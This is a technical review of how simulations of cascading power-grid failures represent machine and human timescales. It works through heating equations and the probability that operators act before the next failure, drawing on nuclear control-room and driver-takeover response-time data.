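# Machine speed and human response time in simulations of cascading failure

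## What cascade simulations contain, and the speeds at which machines and people act

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a chain of failures in which each failure makes further failures more likely. The best-known cases occur in power grids. When a transmission line drops out, its power shifts at once to other lines. This may overload some of them, and if they drop out too, even fewer lines are left to carry the same power. Nuclear plants and financial markets can also fail in chains. All of these systems have automatic controllers, which are devices or programs, such as protection relays and trading algorithms, that act without waiting for a person. Operators, the people in a control room or in charge of an automated system, can also intervene, but they first have to notice the trouble and work out what it is.

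Large cascades are rare, and engineers cannot start one on a working grid to study it, so they rely heavily on computer simulation. These simulations have to represent both machines and people, which act at very different speeds.

### The parts of a simulation

*Risk Assessment of Cascading Outages* (2012), a review of the field by Vaiman, Bell and colleagues for the engineering society IEEE, defines a cascading outage as a sequence in which an initial disturbance triggers one or more dependent outages. To simulate one, a program needs a model of the system, rules for when components fail, and a representation of the automatic controllers. For a power grid, the system model consists of the lines, the generators, customer demand and the equations that give the power flow on each line.

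*Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Dai, Preece and Panteli, 2022) describes how these parts work together in a generic loop. The program computes the starting state and disconnects the components chosen as the initial failure. It checks whether the network has split into islands and shuts down any island that has no generator. Then it simulates the physics until some quantity, such as the current on a line, crosses a relay's threshold. It carries out the relay's action, checks for islands again, and continues until a preset time. The output is an ordered list of failures and the amount of demand lost.

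No operator appears in that loop. Vaiman and colleagues note that simulations typically leave out human factors because people's actions are so hard to model. *Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach* (Schläpfer, Kessler and Kröger, 2012) does include operators in the model it applies to a test grid and the Swiss high-voltage grid. The simulated operators receive an alarm when a line exceeds its rating. After a delay, they change the output of power plants to relieve the line (redispatch) or deliberately disconnect some customers (load shedding).

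One run simulates one possible course of events, and there are too many possibilities to simulate them all. Vaiman and colleagues put the number of combinations of three failures at more than 10¹¹ for a grid of more than 10,000 components, so simulators sample. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the run many times, each time drawing the uncertain quantities at random, such as which components fail first or the exact current at which a relay trips. The average and spread of the results give an estimate of the risk. Henneaux, Kirschen and Labeau (2014) used 50,000 runs on a test grid with eight power plants in *Methodologies for a dynamic probabilistic risk assessment of the fast cascade*.

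The number of runs needed depends on the grid. Dai and colleagues started cascades with randomly chosen pairs of failures. The average demand lost had settled after about 1,000 pairs on a grid of 200 nodes, but was still rising after 2,000 pairs on a grid of 2,000 nodes.

### How simulated time moves

The simplest way to advance the clock is in fixed time steps. The program updates every quantity, moves on by a fraction of a second and updates again. It misses anything that begins and ends between two updates, so the length of the step matters. Dai and colleagues ran the same 1,000 initial failures on the 200-node grid with steps from 0.01 to 0.3 seconds. The average demand lost stayed at about 47 megawatts for steps up to 0.1 seconds, but fell to 39.5 at 0.3 seconds because the longer steps skipped some of the automatic load shedding. Computing time fell modestly, from about 20 hours at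 the shortest step to 14.8 at 0.1 seconds and 12.5 at the longest. At 0.1 seconds per step, one simulated hour takes 36,000 steps, and nearly all of them record no failure in a cascade whose failures come many minutes apart.

An event-driven simulation avoids this by jumping from one event to the next, so it must calculate when the next event will occur. In *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, Anghel, Werley and Motter draw the times of random line failures from an exponential distribution, the standard description of waiting times for events that occur at a constant average rate. They use the physics of heating to calculate when an overloaded line will fail. A program can then move straight to whichever failure comes first.

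Agent-based models treat each line, generator or operator as a separate object with its own rules, and the behaviour of the whole system emerges from their interaction. Schläpfer and colleagues give each object a small set of states and conditions for moving between them. Their operator is idle until an alarm arrives, then tries to reach a colleague, then looks for a solution. This approach makes it easy to include a person in the model and to change how long that person takes, but it can be slow to run. Simulating about 1,000 years of the researchers' test grid took around 50 hours on a single desktop computer of the time.

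### Typical speeds

A grid's frequency, 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe, falls when demand exceeds generation, and much of the automatic equipment responds to that fall. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, orders the responses by speed. Governors, which act on a generator much like cruise control on a car, respond first. If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers. Secondary control follows over some minutes, through both a central computer and manual adjustments by dispatchers. Tertiary control, which deploys and rebuilds reserves, takes longer still.

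An overloaded line takes time to heat, so owners rate it for the load it can carry for a stated period. NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings* (2024) uses ratings for 15 minutes and for about four hours. *Order Granting Clarification* (2008), from the US energy regulator FERC, cites a rule that gives operators at most 30 minutes to end a violation of certain grid limits set to prevent cascades.

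| Process | What acts | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a short-circuited line | Relay and circuit breaker | 0.1 seconds (simulated case) | Henneaux and colleagues |
| First adjustment of generator output | Governor | Milliseconds to seconds | NERC |
| Automatic load shedding | Relay | Fractions of a second to seconds after the frequency reaches the trigger | NERC |
| Refreshing control-room measurements | Data system | Every 2 to 6 seconds | NERC |
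| Secondary control | Central computer and dispatchers | 1 to 10 minutes | NERC |
| Contact between two neighbouring control rooms | Operators | 2 minutes (model assumption) | Schläpfer and colleagues |
| Redispatch | Operators and power plants | Minutes | Dai and colleagues |
| Heating of an overloaded line | Physics | 15 minutes or about 4 hours, at the load rated for that period | NERC |
| Ending a violation of a cascade-related limit | Operators | 30 minutes at most | FERC |
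| Tertiary control | Mostly operators | 10 minutes to hours | NERC |

These figures are of different kinds. The ranges for frequency control describe services that run every day, while the half hour is a legal maximum and so is weak evidence of how fast operators usually act. Schläpfer and colleagues chose the two minutes for contact between control rooms for their model without citing a measurement.

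### The slow and the fast cascade

Henneaux and colleagues divide a typical blackout into two phases, a slow cascade with failures minutes to hours apart and a fast cascade with failures milliseconds to tens of seconds apart.

Grid companies run their systems so that the loss of any single component leaves the rest stable, a practice known as the N-1 rule. Customers therefore usually keep their power after a first failure, but power shifts onto other lines and some of them heat up. Operators can end the cascade if they relieve those lines, by redispatch or load shedding, before the next failure. Vaiman and colleagues report that more than half of the past blackouts analysed in Europe and the Americas progressed slowly, so operators often have this opportunity.

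If the operators fail to stop the cascade, each further failure weakens the grid until one makes it electrically unstable. The devices that protect single components then start to do harm. A distance relay, for example, detects a short circuit from the ratio of voltage to current, which drops sharply when a fault occurs. Very heavy flow at low voltage also lowers that ratio, so the relay may disconnect a line that has no fault, as happened in North America in 2003. Losing the line causes swings in power and voltage, which trip more lines and then generators. Henneaux and colleagues argue that from this point only electrical transients and protection devices drive the cascade. Even random equipment failures hardly matter, because they are so unlikely in so short a time.

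Their test case begins with one line already lost, as if in an earlier slow cascade, and a short circuit on the line beside it. Within a tenth of a second, the relay disconnects the second line. Automatic load shedding starts about two seconds after the short circuit, two generators trip moments later, and the last block of customers loses power at 3.9 seconds. A control room's measurements refresh roughly once in that time. The grid survives but loses 28 per cent of its load.

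That result assumes that every protection device works perfectly. When Henneaux and colleagues allowed for devices that trip wrongly or fail to trip, the average loss rose to 41 per cent and the probability of a blackout to 0.15. They had only rough failure statistics from the Finnish grid, so the exact numbers are not reliable. Still, the outcome varied widely from run to run, even though the model included no human action.

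Real events move at a similar pace. In November 2006, a manual switching operation at a German substation set off line trips that split the European grid into three parts within 19 seconds. Automatic load shedding of about 17,000 megawatts then prevented a blackout in the western part. The 2025 collapse in Spain and Portugal took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. People influence a fast cascade beforehand, by choosing the relay settings and deciding how much load to shed at which frequency. In *Reliability analysis of defense plans against slow and fast cascading phenomena*, Panteli, Crossley and Kirschen (2013) assess operators' ineffective responses early in a disturbance and the reliability of automatic schemes against fast events.

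### Response time and time available

Response time runs from the first detectable sign of trouble until the operator's corrective action takes effect. It has five stages. Detection lasts until the operator notices the sign, and diagnosis until the operator knows what is wrong. During decision, the operator chooses a remedy. Communication covers the calls to anyone who must agree to the remedy or help carry it out, and execution lasts until the equipment has responded. The stages can overlap or occur in a different order, and a simulation may contain only some of them. In the model of Schläpfer and colleagues, detection is instantaneous because the alarm reaches the operator the moment a line exceeds its rating. Neighbouring operators then take two minutes to contact each other, and a further delay represents the time needed to find a solution. Execution is also instantaneous, because the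 model ignores limits on how quickly power plants can change their output.

The time available runs from the same first sign until the next failure, or until action can no longer help. Suppose a line will trip 12 minutes after the first alarm, and the power plants need five minutes to respond to an order. An operator who chooses the right remedy in the ninth minute is too late.

The physics of heating shows how strongly time available depends on the size of an overload. In the model of Anghel and colleagues, a line warms towards a new equilibrium temperature and fails when it reaches the temperature it would have at a steady load equal to its rating. If the line had been running steadily at a fraction *a* of its rating and the load jumps to a multiple *b*, their equations give a time to failure of

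*t* = (1/ν) × ln[(*b*² − *a*²) / (*b*² − 1)],

where ν is the rate at which the line sheds heat to the air. For a line that had been at 70 per cent of its rating, a jump to 110 per cent leaves about 1.2 units of 1/ν. A jump to 150 per cent leaves about a third of one unit. The operator facing the larger overload has less than a third of the time.

Schläpfer and colleagues let a line trip when its flow reaches a random threshold between 100 and 140 per cent of its rating, however long it has been overloaded. A line above its threshold trips immediately, which leaves the operator no time to act, while a line below it can stay overloaded indefinitely. On real grids, the time available depends partly on how relays are set. In its relay guidance, NERC tells owners to set them so that they do not disconnect an overloaded line before operators have had a chance to relieve the overload.

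Every cascade simulation assumes something about human response time, even if it does not model people. The simulator in *Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020) leaves operators out and stops each run after one hour, on the ground that this is the typical timescale of their actions, so it in effect assumes that operators take an hour to act. Schläpfer and colleagues criticised earlier models for assuming that corrective action takes no time. Either assumption may be harmless. An operator who needs two minutes and one who needs twenty will both be too late if the next failure is half a second away, and both will probably succeed if it is five hours away. The assumed delay matters when the time available falls within the range of plausible response times.

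## Calculating whether an operator acts before the next failure

In *Two-level blackout probabilistic risk analysis*, Henneaux, Faghihi and colleagues simulate slow cascades as a race between the operators' response to a first failure and the next failure. In each run, the program draws a time for every possible failure and a time for the operators' corrective action. If a failure comes first, the program recalculates the flows and temperatures, and a new race begins. If the operators restore a secure state first, the run ends safely. A single race is simple enough to calculate by hand.

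### The probability of a late response

Let *R* be the response time and *A* the time available. Both vary from one occasion to the next, and the operator is late whenever *R* exceeds *A*. If the next failure comes exactly *t* minutes after the first sign of trouble, the probability of being late is the probability that *R* is longer than *t*. Averaging this over all values of *t*, weighted by how likely each is, gives

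P(late) = ∫₀^∞ P(*R* > *t*) *g*(*t*) d*t*,

where *g*(*t*) is the probability density of the time available. The formula assumes that *R* and *A* vary independently of each other. If the time available is always the same, the integral reduces to P(*R* > *A*).

The same integral appears in the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a 2022 method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for estimating human error probability, the chance that a required action is wrong, missing or too late. In this method, *P*ₜ is the probability that a crew working at a normal pace runs out of time, and *P*_c is the probability that the crew fails even though it has enough time. The total is 1 − (1 − *P*_c)(1 − *P*ₜ), so a 10 per cent chance of lateness and a 5 per cent chance of a mistake make 14.5 per cent. The method counts the effect of stress from time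 pressure in *P*_c. Kamyab, Labeau and Henneaux (2024) point out that power grid operators under stress may also act too late or make matters worse, and they compare the risk with perfect, imperfect and no manual action.

To use the integral, an analyst needs a distribution for each of the two times. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, offer guidance on deriving them from research, data and expert judgement. The easiest choice mathematically is the exponential distribution for both. If failures arrive at a constant average rate *f* and responses at a constant average rate *r*, then P(*R* > *t*) = e^(−*rt*) and *g*(*t*) = *f* e^(−*ft*), and the integral gives

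P(failure comes first) = *f* / (*f* + *r*).

Suppose a grid has one random failure a day on average and operators take an average of an hour to act. The next failure then occurs before they act 4 per cent of the time. If failures become ten times as frequent, the figure rises to 29 per cent. Henneaux and colleagues put the time between independent failures at some hours to several weeks, and operators' response times at tens of minutes to some hours. A second independent failure will therefore rarely occur before operators act, and they conclude that dependent failures are a likelier explanation for blackouts.

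The exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that the expected remaining wait is the same however long the wait has already lasted. This is reasonable for a random equipment fault, but it poorly describes an overheating line, which gets closer to failure every minute, or an operator, who usually gets closer to a diagnosis. The distribution also makes very fast responses too common. With a mean response time of ten minutes, almost one operator in ten would finish within the first minute.

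### How long an overloaded line leaves

The formula given earlier for an overheating line's time to failure follows from the way the line gains and loses heat. In the model of Anghel and colleagues, current heats the line in proportion to its square, and the air cools the line in proportion to the temperature difference between them. Under a constant flow, the temperature after time *t* is

*T*(*t*) = *T*ₑ + (*T*(0) − *T*ₑ) e^(−ν*t*),

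where *T*(0) is the starting temperature, *T*ₑ is the equilibrium temperature for that flow and ν is the cooling rate. The time constant, 1/ν, is the time the line takes to cover about 63 per cent of the distance to equilibrium. The line fails when it reaches its critical temperature, *T*_c. Setting *T*(*t*) equal to *T*_c and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (1/ν) × ln[(*T*ₑ − *T*(0)) / (*T*ₑ − *T*_c)].

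Anghel and colleagues print this fraction with the numerator and denominator swapped. This must be a mistake, because the line starts below its critical temperature, so their version takes the logarithm of a number smaller than one and gives a negative time. Athari (2017), in *Studying Cascading Overload Failures under High Penetration of Wind Generation*, has them in the right order.

A line's equilibrium temperature rise above the surrounding air grows with the square of the flow. If the rise at rated load counts as 1, a line that has been running steadily at 80 per cent of its rating starts at 0.8² = 0.64 and fails at 1. At 120 per cent load, its equilibrium rise is 1.2² = 1.44. The gap to equilibrium is therefore 0.80 at the start and 0.44 at failure, a ratio of 1.82, whose natural logarithm is 0.60. Multiplying this by a time constant of 15 minutes gives 9.0 minutes to failure. The same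 calculation gives 22.6 minutes at 105 per cent load and 3.8 minutes at 150 per cent.

The 15-minute time constant is typical for overhead lines, according to *Using conservative voltage reduction and dynamic thermal rating for congestion management* (2023), which gives about 4 hours for transformers and 8 for underground cables. Other simulations use very different values. Athari assumes 7.5 minutes for a common type of conductor, which would halve all three results. In an example run by Anghel and colleagues, two lines at about 120 per cent load last 3.6 hours. To give that result, the heating equation would need a time constant of about three hours, even if the lines had carried no load beforehand.

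The equation also simplifies the physics. *Dynamic Line Ratings in AC Optimal Power Flow* (Rabecq, Lee and Sun, 2025) includes heat from the sun and heat radiated by the line, which rises with the fourth power of temperature. *Efficient Simulation of Temperature Evolution of Overhead Transmission Lines* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2017) derives an exponential curve of the same form from a similarly full model, with the rate chosen so that the curve never gives a lower temperature than the more detailed solution. Any error then leaves operators with more time than calculated, which is safer for a warning than leaving them with less.

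Wind can matter far more than these refinements. In Anghel and colleagues' equations, cooling grows with the square root of wind speed, so halving the wind lowers the load a line can carry indefinitely by 16 per cent. A line that has settled at 80 per cent of its rating in this lighter wind and then jumps to 105 per cent reaches its limit in 3.3 minutes instead of 22.6. If the wind is twice as strong as the rating assumes, the same line never reaches its limit.

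A relay may disconnect the line before it overheats. Many relays follow an inverse-time curve, so they trip sooner when the overload is larger. *Centralized Load Shedding Based on Thermal Limit of Transmission Lines* (2016) uses such a curve to calculate how long each overloaded line has left, and uses the most overloaded line to decide which customers to disconnect first. *Resilience Analysis and Cascading Failure Modeling of Power Systems under Extreme Temperatures* (2020) adds up each line's overload over time and trips the line when the total passes a limit, so doubling a constant overload halves the time left. The operator has until the line overheats or the relay trips, whichever comes first, so a simulation that includes only heating may give its operators too much time.

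### A worked example

The response time also needs a distribution. A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Most responses then cluster around the median, and a few take much longer. The parameter σ sets the spread. With a median of 10 minutes and a σ of 0.6, about two thirds of responses take between 5.5 and 18 minutes. For a median *m* and a fixed time available *A*, the probability of being late is

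P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(*A*/*m*) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The table combines this formula with the heating equation. All the inputs are illustrative: a line that starts at 80 per cent of its rating, a time constant of 15 minutes, a σ of 0.6 and medians of 10 and 5 minutes.

| New load (% of rating) | Time available (minutes) | Late, median response 10 minutes | Late, median response 5 minutes |
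|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 22.6 | 9% | 1% |
| 110 | 15.0 | 25% | 3% |
| 120 | 9.0 | 57% | 17% |
| 150 | 3.8 | 95% | 68% |

Halving the median response time helps most at 120 per cent load, where it cuts the chance of being late by 40 percentage points. At 105 per cent, the slower operators usually act in time, so halving the response time helps little. At 150 per cent, even the faster operators miss the deadline in two cases out of three.

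The formula depends only on the ratio of *A* to *m*, so doubling the line's time constant has the same effect as halving the operators' median response time. An error in the thermal data therefore affects the result as much as an equal percentage error in the response-time data. With Athari's time constant of 7.5 minutes instead of 15, operators with a 10-minute median would be late in 42 per cent of cases at 105 per cent load, instead of 9 per cent.

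The spread of response times also matters. The NRC suggests a σ of 0.28 for actions inside a nuclear control room, less than half the value in the table. With that σ and a 10-minute median, the chance of being late at 105 per cent load falls from 9 to 0.2 per cent. At 120 per cent load it rises from 57 to 65 per cent, because the deadline is shorter than the median and fewer operators are fast enough to meet it.

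### Fixed and random delays

Many simulations give the operator a fixed delay, such as the two minutes that one model of the Swiss grid allows for neighbouring control rooms to make contact. With a fixed delay, the operator either always or never meets a given deadline. An operator who always takes 10 minutes will always meet a 15-minute deadline, but one whose response time is lognormal with the same median and a σ of 0.6 will miss it a quarter of the time. Using the mean of this distribution as the fixed delay would still hide those misses, because the slow responses raise the mean to 12 minutes, which is within the deadline.

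A fixed delay can also underestimate the operator. The line at 120 per cent load has a 9-minute deadline, which an operator with a fixed 10-minute delay always misses and the lognormal operator meets 43 per cent of the time. A simulation with fixed delays can therefore show operators always succeeding in one scenario and always failing in a slightly harder one. For the lognormal operator to be late only 5 per cent of the time, the deadline must be about 27 minutes, nearly three times the median response time.

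Treating the deadline as fixed causes a similar error. NRC gives an example in which half the crews finish within 20 minutes and 95 per cent within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. With lognormal distributions for both times, the crew is late in 0.29 per cent of cases. Fixing the time available at 30 minutes reduces this to 0.013 per cent, about one twentieth of that. NRC therefore warns that using a single value for the time available underestimates the risk, and its software does not accept a single value for the response time.

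The shape of the distribution can matter even more. When NRC keeps the same two percentiles for the time available but switches to a Weibull distribution, which in this case gives more weight to very short times, the probability of being late rises to 2.5 per cent. Probabilities this small depend on the extremes of both distributions, where data are scarcest. In the line example, the response times already vary so much that giving the 15-minute deadline a lognormal spread with a σ of 0.3 raises the chance of being late only from 25 to 27 per cent.

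### Later failures in the same cascade

If the operators don't act before the first failure, acting before the second is usually harder, because the failed line's power adds to the load on the remaining lines. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) includes this effect in the probability of each further outage, which is negligible for a lightly loaded line and rises with load.

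The remaining lines may already be hot. A line that jumps to 120 per cent of its rating reaches its temperature limit in 9.0 minutes if it had been running steadily at 80 per cent, but in only 3.0 minutes if it had been running at 95 per cent. As more lines become overloaded, the operators have to act before the first of them reaches its limit.

In Athari's simulations on a test grid of 300 nodes, the time an operator has to act can shrink abruptly. At the smallest wind forecast error that produced a cascade, the first line tripped after 54.7 minutes and the second 0.3 minutes later. At the peak, up to 12 lines tripped per minute, or one every five seconds. The rate later fell to about one a minute as the grid broke into islands and lost load. In the run by Anghel and colleagues, lines disconnected after 3.6, 3.8, 4.2 and 4.23 hours, leaving gaps of roughly 12, 24 and 2 minutes.

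Real cascades can speed up in the same way. Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues describe the 2003 blackout in North America in *Impacts of Operators' Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids during Cascading Failures*. The first of several high-voltage lines in Ohio failed at 2:02 pm. After 4:05 pm, the cascade spread across the whole northeastern grid within five minutes.

Whatever made the operators late in one race may still be there in the next, so the probabilities cannot simply be multiplied as if each race were independent. In 2003, an alarm system in an Ohio control room had failed, and the operators did not recognise that the grid was deteriorating as one line after another dropped out. Wang and colleagues point out that stress, awareness and the time to respond all depend on the state of the grid, so the same event can shorten the deadline and slow the response. NRC notes that slow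 crews leave themselves less time for later actions, and that in reality there are "no truly independent opportunities to correct the errors".

The figures in the table show the size of the mistake. Suppose three lines overload one after another, to 105, 120 and 150 per cent of their ratings, each after running at 80 per cent. All three fail only if the operators, whose median response time is 10 minutes, are late every time. Applying the 9 per cent chance of losing the first race to all three races gives a probability of 0.07 per cent. Using the correct deadline for each race gives about 5 per cent, but still treats the operators' speed in each race as independent. If a crew works at the same pace throughout, one that misses the first deadline of 22.6 minutes also misses the two shorter ones, so the probability is 9 per cent.

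Dependence between races can also help the operators. The calculations so far assume that the operators start over after each failure. If the remedy they were preparing for the first line would also relieve the other two, they can continue with it. They then lose all three races only if they need more than the combined 35.4 minutes, which happens in about 2 per cent of cases.

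## How long people take to respond, and how simulations express it

The operators' response times in the worked example had a median of 10 minutes and a σ of 0.6, both chosen for illustration. Most published measurements of real control-room crews come from nuclear training simulators, so modellers of other systems usually have to use nuclear data.

Simulations express human delay in four main ways. The simplest is a fixed lag, such as the reaction time that aircraft designers assume for pilots. A distribution, usually lognormal, gives a different delay in each run. A curve of error probability against time gives the chance that operators have not responded after a given number of minutes. A sum of task times adds the times for small steps such as reading a gauge. The curve and the distribution hold the same information, because if 10 per cent of crews have not responded after ten minutes,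 the other 90 per cent responded within that time. A program can therefore draw a random number between 0 and 1 and read a response time off the curve.

The inputs can be very rough. *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* (Boring, Shirley and colleagues, 2014) describes an early model from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The model draws each delay from a lognormal distribution. Task complexity sets the central value at 5, 15 or 45 minutes, and stress sets the spread at 5, 15 or 30 minutes. The complexity and stress ratings stay the same throughout the accident, whatever happens to the plant.

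### The THERP diagnosis curve

The best-known curve comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), set out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. It gives the probability that a control-room team has not yet diagnosed an abnormal event. In the nominal version, this probability is 1 after one minute, 0.1 after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20, 0.001 after 30 and 0.0001 after an hour. If a second abnormal event occurs, the analyst allows ten more minutes to diagnose it. The curve covers only diagnosis, so the analyst must add the time needed to carry out the remedy.

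Boring and colleagues report that these numbers rest entirely on expert consensus rather than measurements, and repeat an earlier verdict that the estimates are "highly speculative". The curve also does not account for operators' experience. A simulation could draw diagnosis times from it, but the results would be no more reliable than the experts' guesses.

### HCR/ORE and its simulator data

The Human Cognitive Reliability method (HCR) came from EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry. To test and improve it, EPRI ran the Operator Reliability Experiments (ORE) in the 1980s, which timed crews from eight nuclear plants in 30 scenarios. Four of the plants had pressurised water reactors and four had boiling water reactors.

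The resulting HCR/ORE correlation is the lognormal formula from the worked example, with the median response time and σ taken from the experiments. The table gives some of the medians that Boring and colleagues reproduce, averaged where EPRI had several for the same action.

| Action | Reactor type | Average median | Range of medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the reactor by hand after the automatic shutdown fails | Pressurised | 16 seconds | 12–23 seconds |
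| Start the backup liquid shutdown system | Boiling | 2.2 minutes | 1.1–3.7 minutes |
| Isolate the damaged steam generator after a tube rupture | Pressurised | 8.3 minutes | 3.7–17 minutes |
| Depressurise and connect another water supply in a blackout | Boiling | 20 minutes | 18–21 minutes |
| Start cooling and depressurising after a small or medium coolant leak | Pressurised | 24 minutes | Not given |

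The medians for isolating a steam generator differ by a factor of more than four. A modeller who uses the average could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The published summary also contains at least one error. For starting a cooling system in a boiling water reactor, it gives an average of 223 seconds, which is outside its own range of 47 to 145 seconds.

The value of σ depends on what prompts the action. For pressurised water reactors, it averaged 0.57 when crews responded to an alarm or a change in a reading. It was 0.38 when they had to act once a reading passed a set value, and 0.77 when they had to act before a reading reached a critical value. The last kind of action leaves crews more choice about when to begin, which may explain the wider spread.

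Nearly all the data concern actions that follow written procedures after an accident has begun, so the correlation is weak evidence of how long people take to respond to a cascade that no procedure anticipates.

### Time required in IDHEAS-ECA

The NRC's method, IDHEAS-ECA, has a counterpart to response time called the time required, which runs until the plant reaches the desired condition. If operators must cool the reactor to a certain temperature, the time required includes the cooling itself, which typically takes much longer than starting it.

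The analyst can estimate a range from simulator records and interviews, or by adding up the times for each stage of the response. In an NRC example, staff take 30 minutes to bring a portable generator into use, or 40 if they are less experienced. If half of all crews finish within 30 minutes and 95 per cent within 40, σ is 0.17.

When the analyst has only one figure, the method treats it as the median and sets σ to 0.28. If the figure is deliberately cautious and meant as the 95th percentile, the method first divides it by 1.585 to get the median. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory derived the 0.28 from the ORE completion times after comparing four distributions and finding that the lognormal fitted best.

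That σ is smaller than any of the averages in EPRI's own summary of the experiments. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024), an overview written at NRC, reports that the 95th percentile in the ORE data can be as much as six times the median, which corresponds to a σ of 1.09. For actions that take a long time, Chang considers a ratio of two a reasonable bound. The next table shows what each value implies when the time available is twice the median response time.

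| Basis for the spread | σ | 95th percentile ÷ median | Probability of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC's generator example | 0.17 | 1.3 | 0.004% |
| NRC's default | 0.28 | 1.6 | 0.7% |
| Chang's bound for long actions | 0.42 | 2.0 | 5% |
| ORE average, response to an alarm | 0.57 | 2.6 | 11% |
| ORE average, action before a critical value | 0.77 | 3.5 | 18% |
| Largest ratio in the ORE data | 1.09 | 6.0 | 26% |

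The median is the same in every row, but using the default spread instead of the largest one in the data cuts the estimated risk by a factor of about 40. Using a single σ for all actions is also doubtful, because the preliminary analysis that Chang cites found a wide spread for control-room actions of less than about 20 minutes and a narrower one for longer actions.

Some of the measured spread may not belong in the calculation. IDHEAS-ECA defines the time required as the time a crew takes without making mistakes, and it counts mistakes separately. The simulator data include crews that made mistakes, such as starting with the wrong procedure before finding the right one, so using all the crews' times counts some errors twice.

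There are few data for work outside the control room. NRC allows the same 0.28 there but warns that the result may be too optimistic, since such work probably varies more. However, its generator example, which is outdoor work, has a smaller spread than the default. Expert consultation has not supplied the missing data. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe a two-and-a-half-hour workshop in which six specialists discussed how to estimate the two times but were not asked for any values.

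### Crews on the Halden simulator

The International HRA Empirical Study compared crews on a research simulator at Halden in Norway. According to Boring and colleagues, 14 crews each handled simple and complex versions of the same accidents. One accident was the rupture of a steam generator tube, which lets radioactive water leak into the steam system. In the complex version, a broken steam line and failed radiation readings hid the usual signs of the leak.

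In the simple version, the crews isolated the damaged steam generator in about 10 to 21 minutes, and only one missed the study's 20-minute limit. In the complex version, they took about 20 to 45 minutes, and seven of the 14 missed its 25-minute limit. The median rose from about 15 minutes to about 26. The crews and the leak were the same, so the crews probably spent most of the extra time working out what was wrong.

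THERP's nominal curve gives only a 1 per cent chance that a team has still not diagnosed an event after 20 minutes. The Halden times include carrying out the isolation, so the two are not directly comparable, but the results from the complex scenario suggest that the curve is too optimistic when the signs are misleading. The results are weaker evidence about very slow responses because, with 14 crews, almost all the information about the slowest 5 per cent comes from one crew.

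### Adding up task times

The keystroke-level model, which software designers use, allows 0.2 seconds for pressing a key, 1.1 for moving a pointer to a target and 1.35 for mental preparation. Idaho National Laboratory's HUNTER software, which simulates a nuclear operator following procedures, adds up times for somewhat larger tasks.

In *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2024) timed such tasks with 20 students and 20 professional operators, each working alone on a simplified reactor simulator. These are the professionals' times in the emergency procedure for a steam generator tube rupture.

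| Task | Mean (seconds) | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical action on the control board | 7.2 | 4.7 | 1–24 |
| Looking for information | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1–19 |
| Obtaining information | 3.7 | 6.2 | 1–42 |
| Selecting or setting a value | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1–10 |
| Decision based on the procedure | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1–13 |

The times do not transfer well between procedures. Selecting or setting a value took 5.3 seconds on average here but 62 seconds during an automatic start-up. In normal operations, some tasks include waiting for the plant to reach a certain state.

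Park and colleagues tested 13 statistical distributions against each set of times. None fitted many of the sets, and for those they assumed a normal distribution, which suits such data poorly. If times for obtaining information were drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation for that task, about a third would be shorter than one second, the shortest time observed. A 2025 follow-up, *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, extends the fitting to four task types from another data-collection scheme.

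When the researchers applied the new times to a long blackout at a nuclear plant, all three operator actions they simulated were faster than with HUNTER's older figures. They suggest that the older figures rested on too few samples, but that people may also act unrealistically fast in the simplified simulator. For work outside the control room, they relied on assumptions, including an average of two and a half hours to deploy mobile equipment.

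Adding up task times can also make the total look too predictable. Suppose a procedure consists of 20 physical actions, each with the mean and standard deviation in the table, and takes 144 seconds on average. If a program draws each action's time independently, quick and slow steps largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is only 21 seconds, or 15 per cent of the mean. If a slow operator is slow at every step, the standard deviation can reach 94 seconds, or 65 per cent. The ORE's σ of 0.57 for responses to alarms corresponds to a standard deviation of 62 per cent of the mean, so real crews seem to vary far more than independent draws do.

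### Taking over from automation

Researchers have measured takeover delay, the time a person takes to resume control from automation, mostly in driving. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until an alert asks the driver to take over, and researchers time the first braking or steering. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found an average of about 2.7 seconds, although the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task, and were faster in urgent situations.

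In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers with no need to hurry took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control.

Urgency can change how quickly people respond, but the calculation of lateness treats response time as independent of the time available. If people speed up when they have less time, estimates based on response times measured in relaxed conditions will overstate how often they miss short deadlines. Hurrying may also lead to more mistakes, so the overall risk may not fall.

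SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center, models the handover from automated to human driving in several steps. The automated vehicle issues a takeover request with a deadline, and the simulated driver responds after a set or randomly drawn delay. If the deadline passes first, the vehicle slows down, if necessary to a stop, until the driver takes over. After the handover, the driver's awareness starts below normal and recovers gradually, during which time the driver judges speeds and distances less accurately. A model that includes only the response time omits this period of poorer control.

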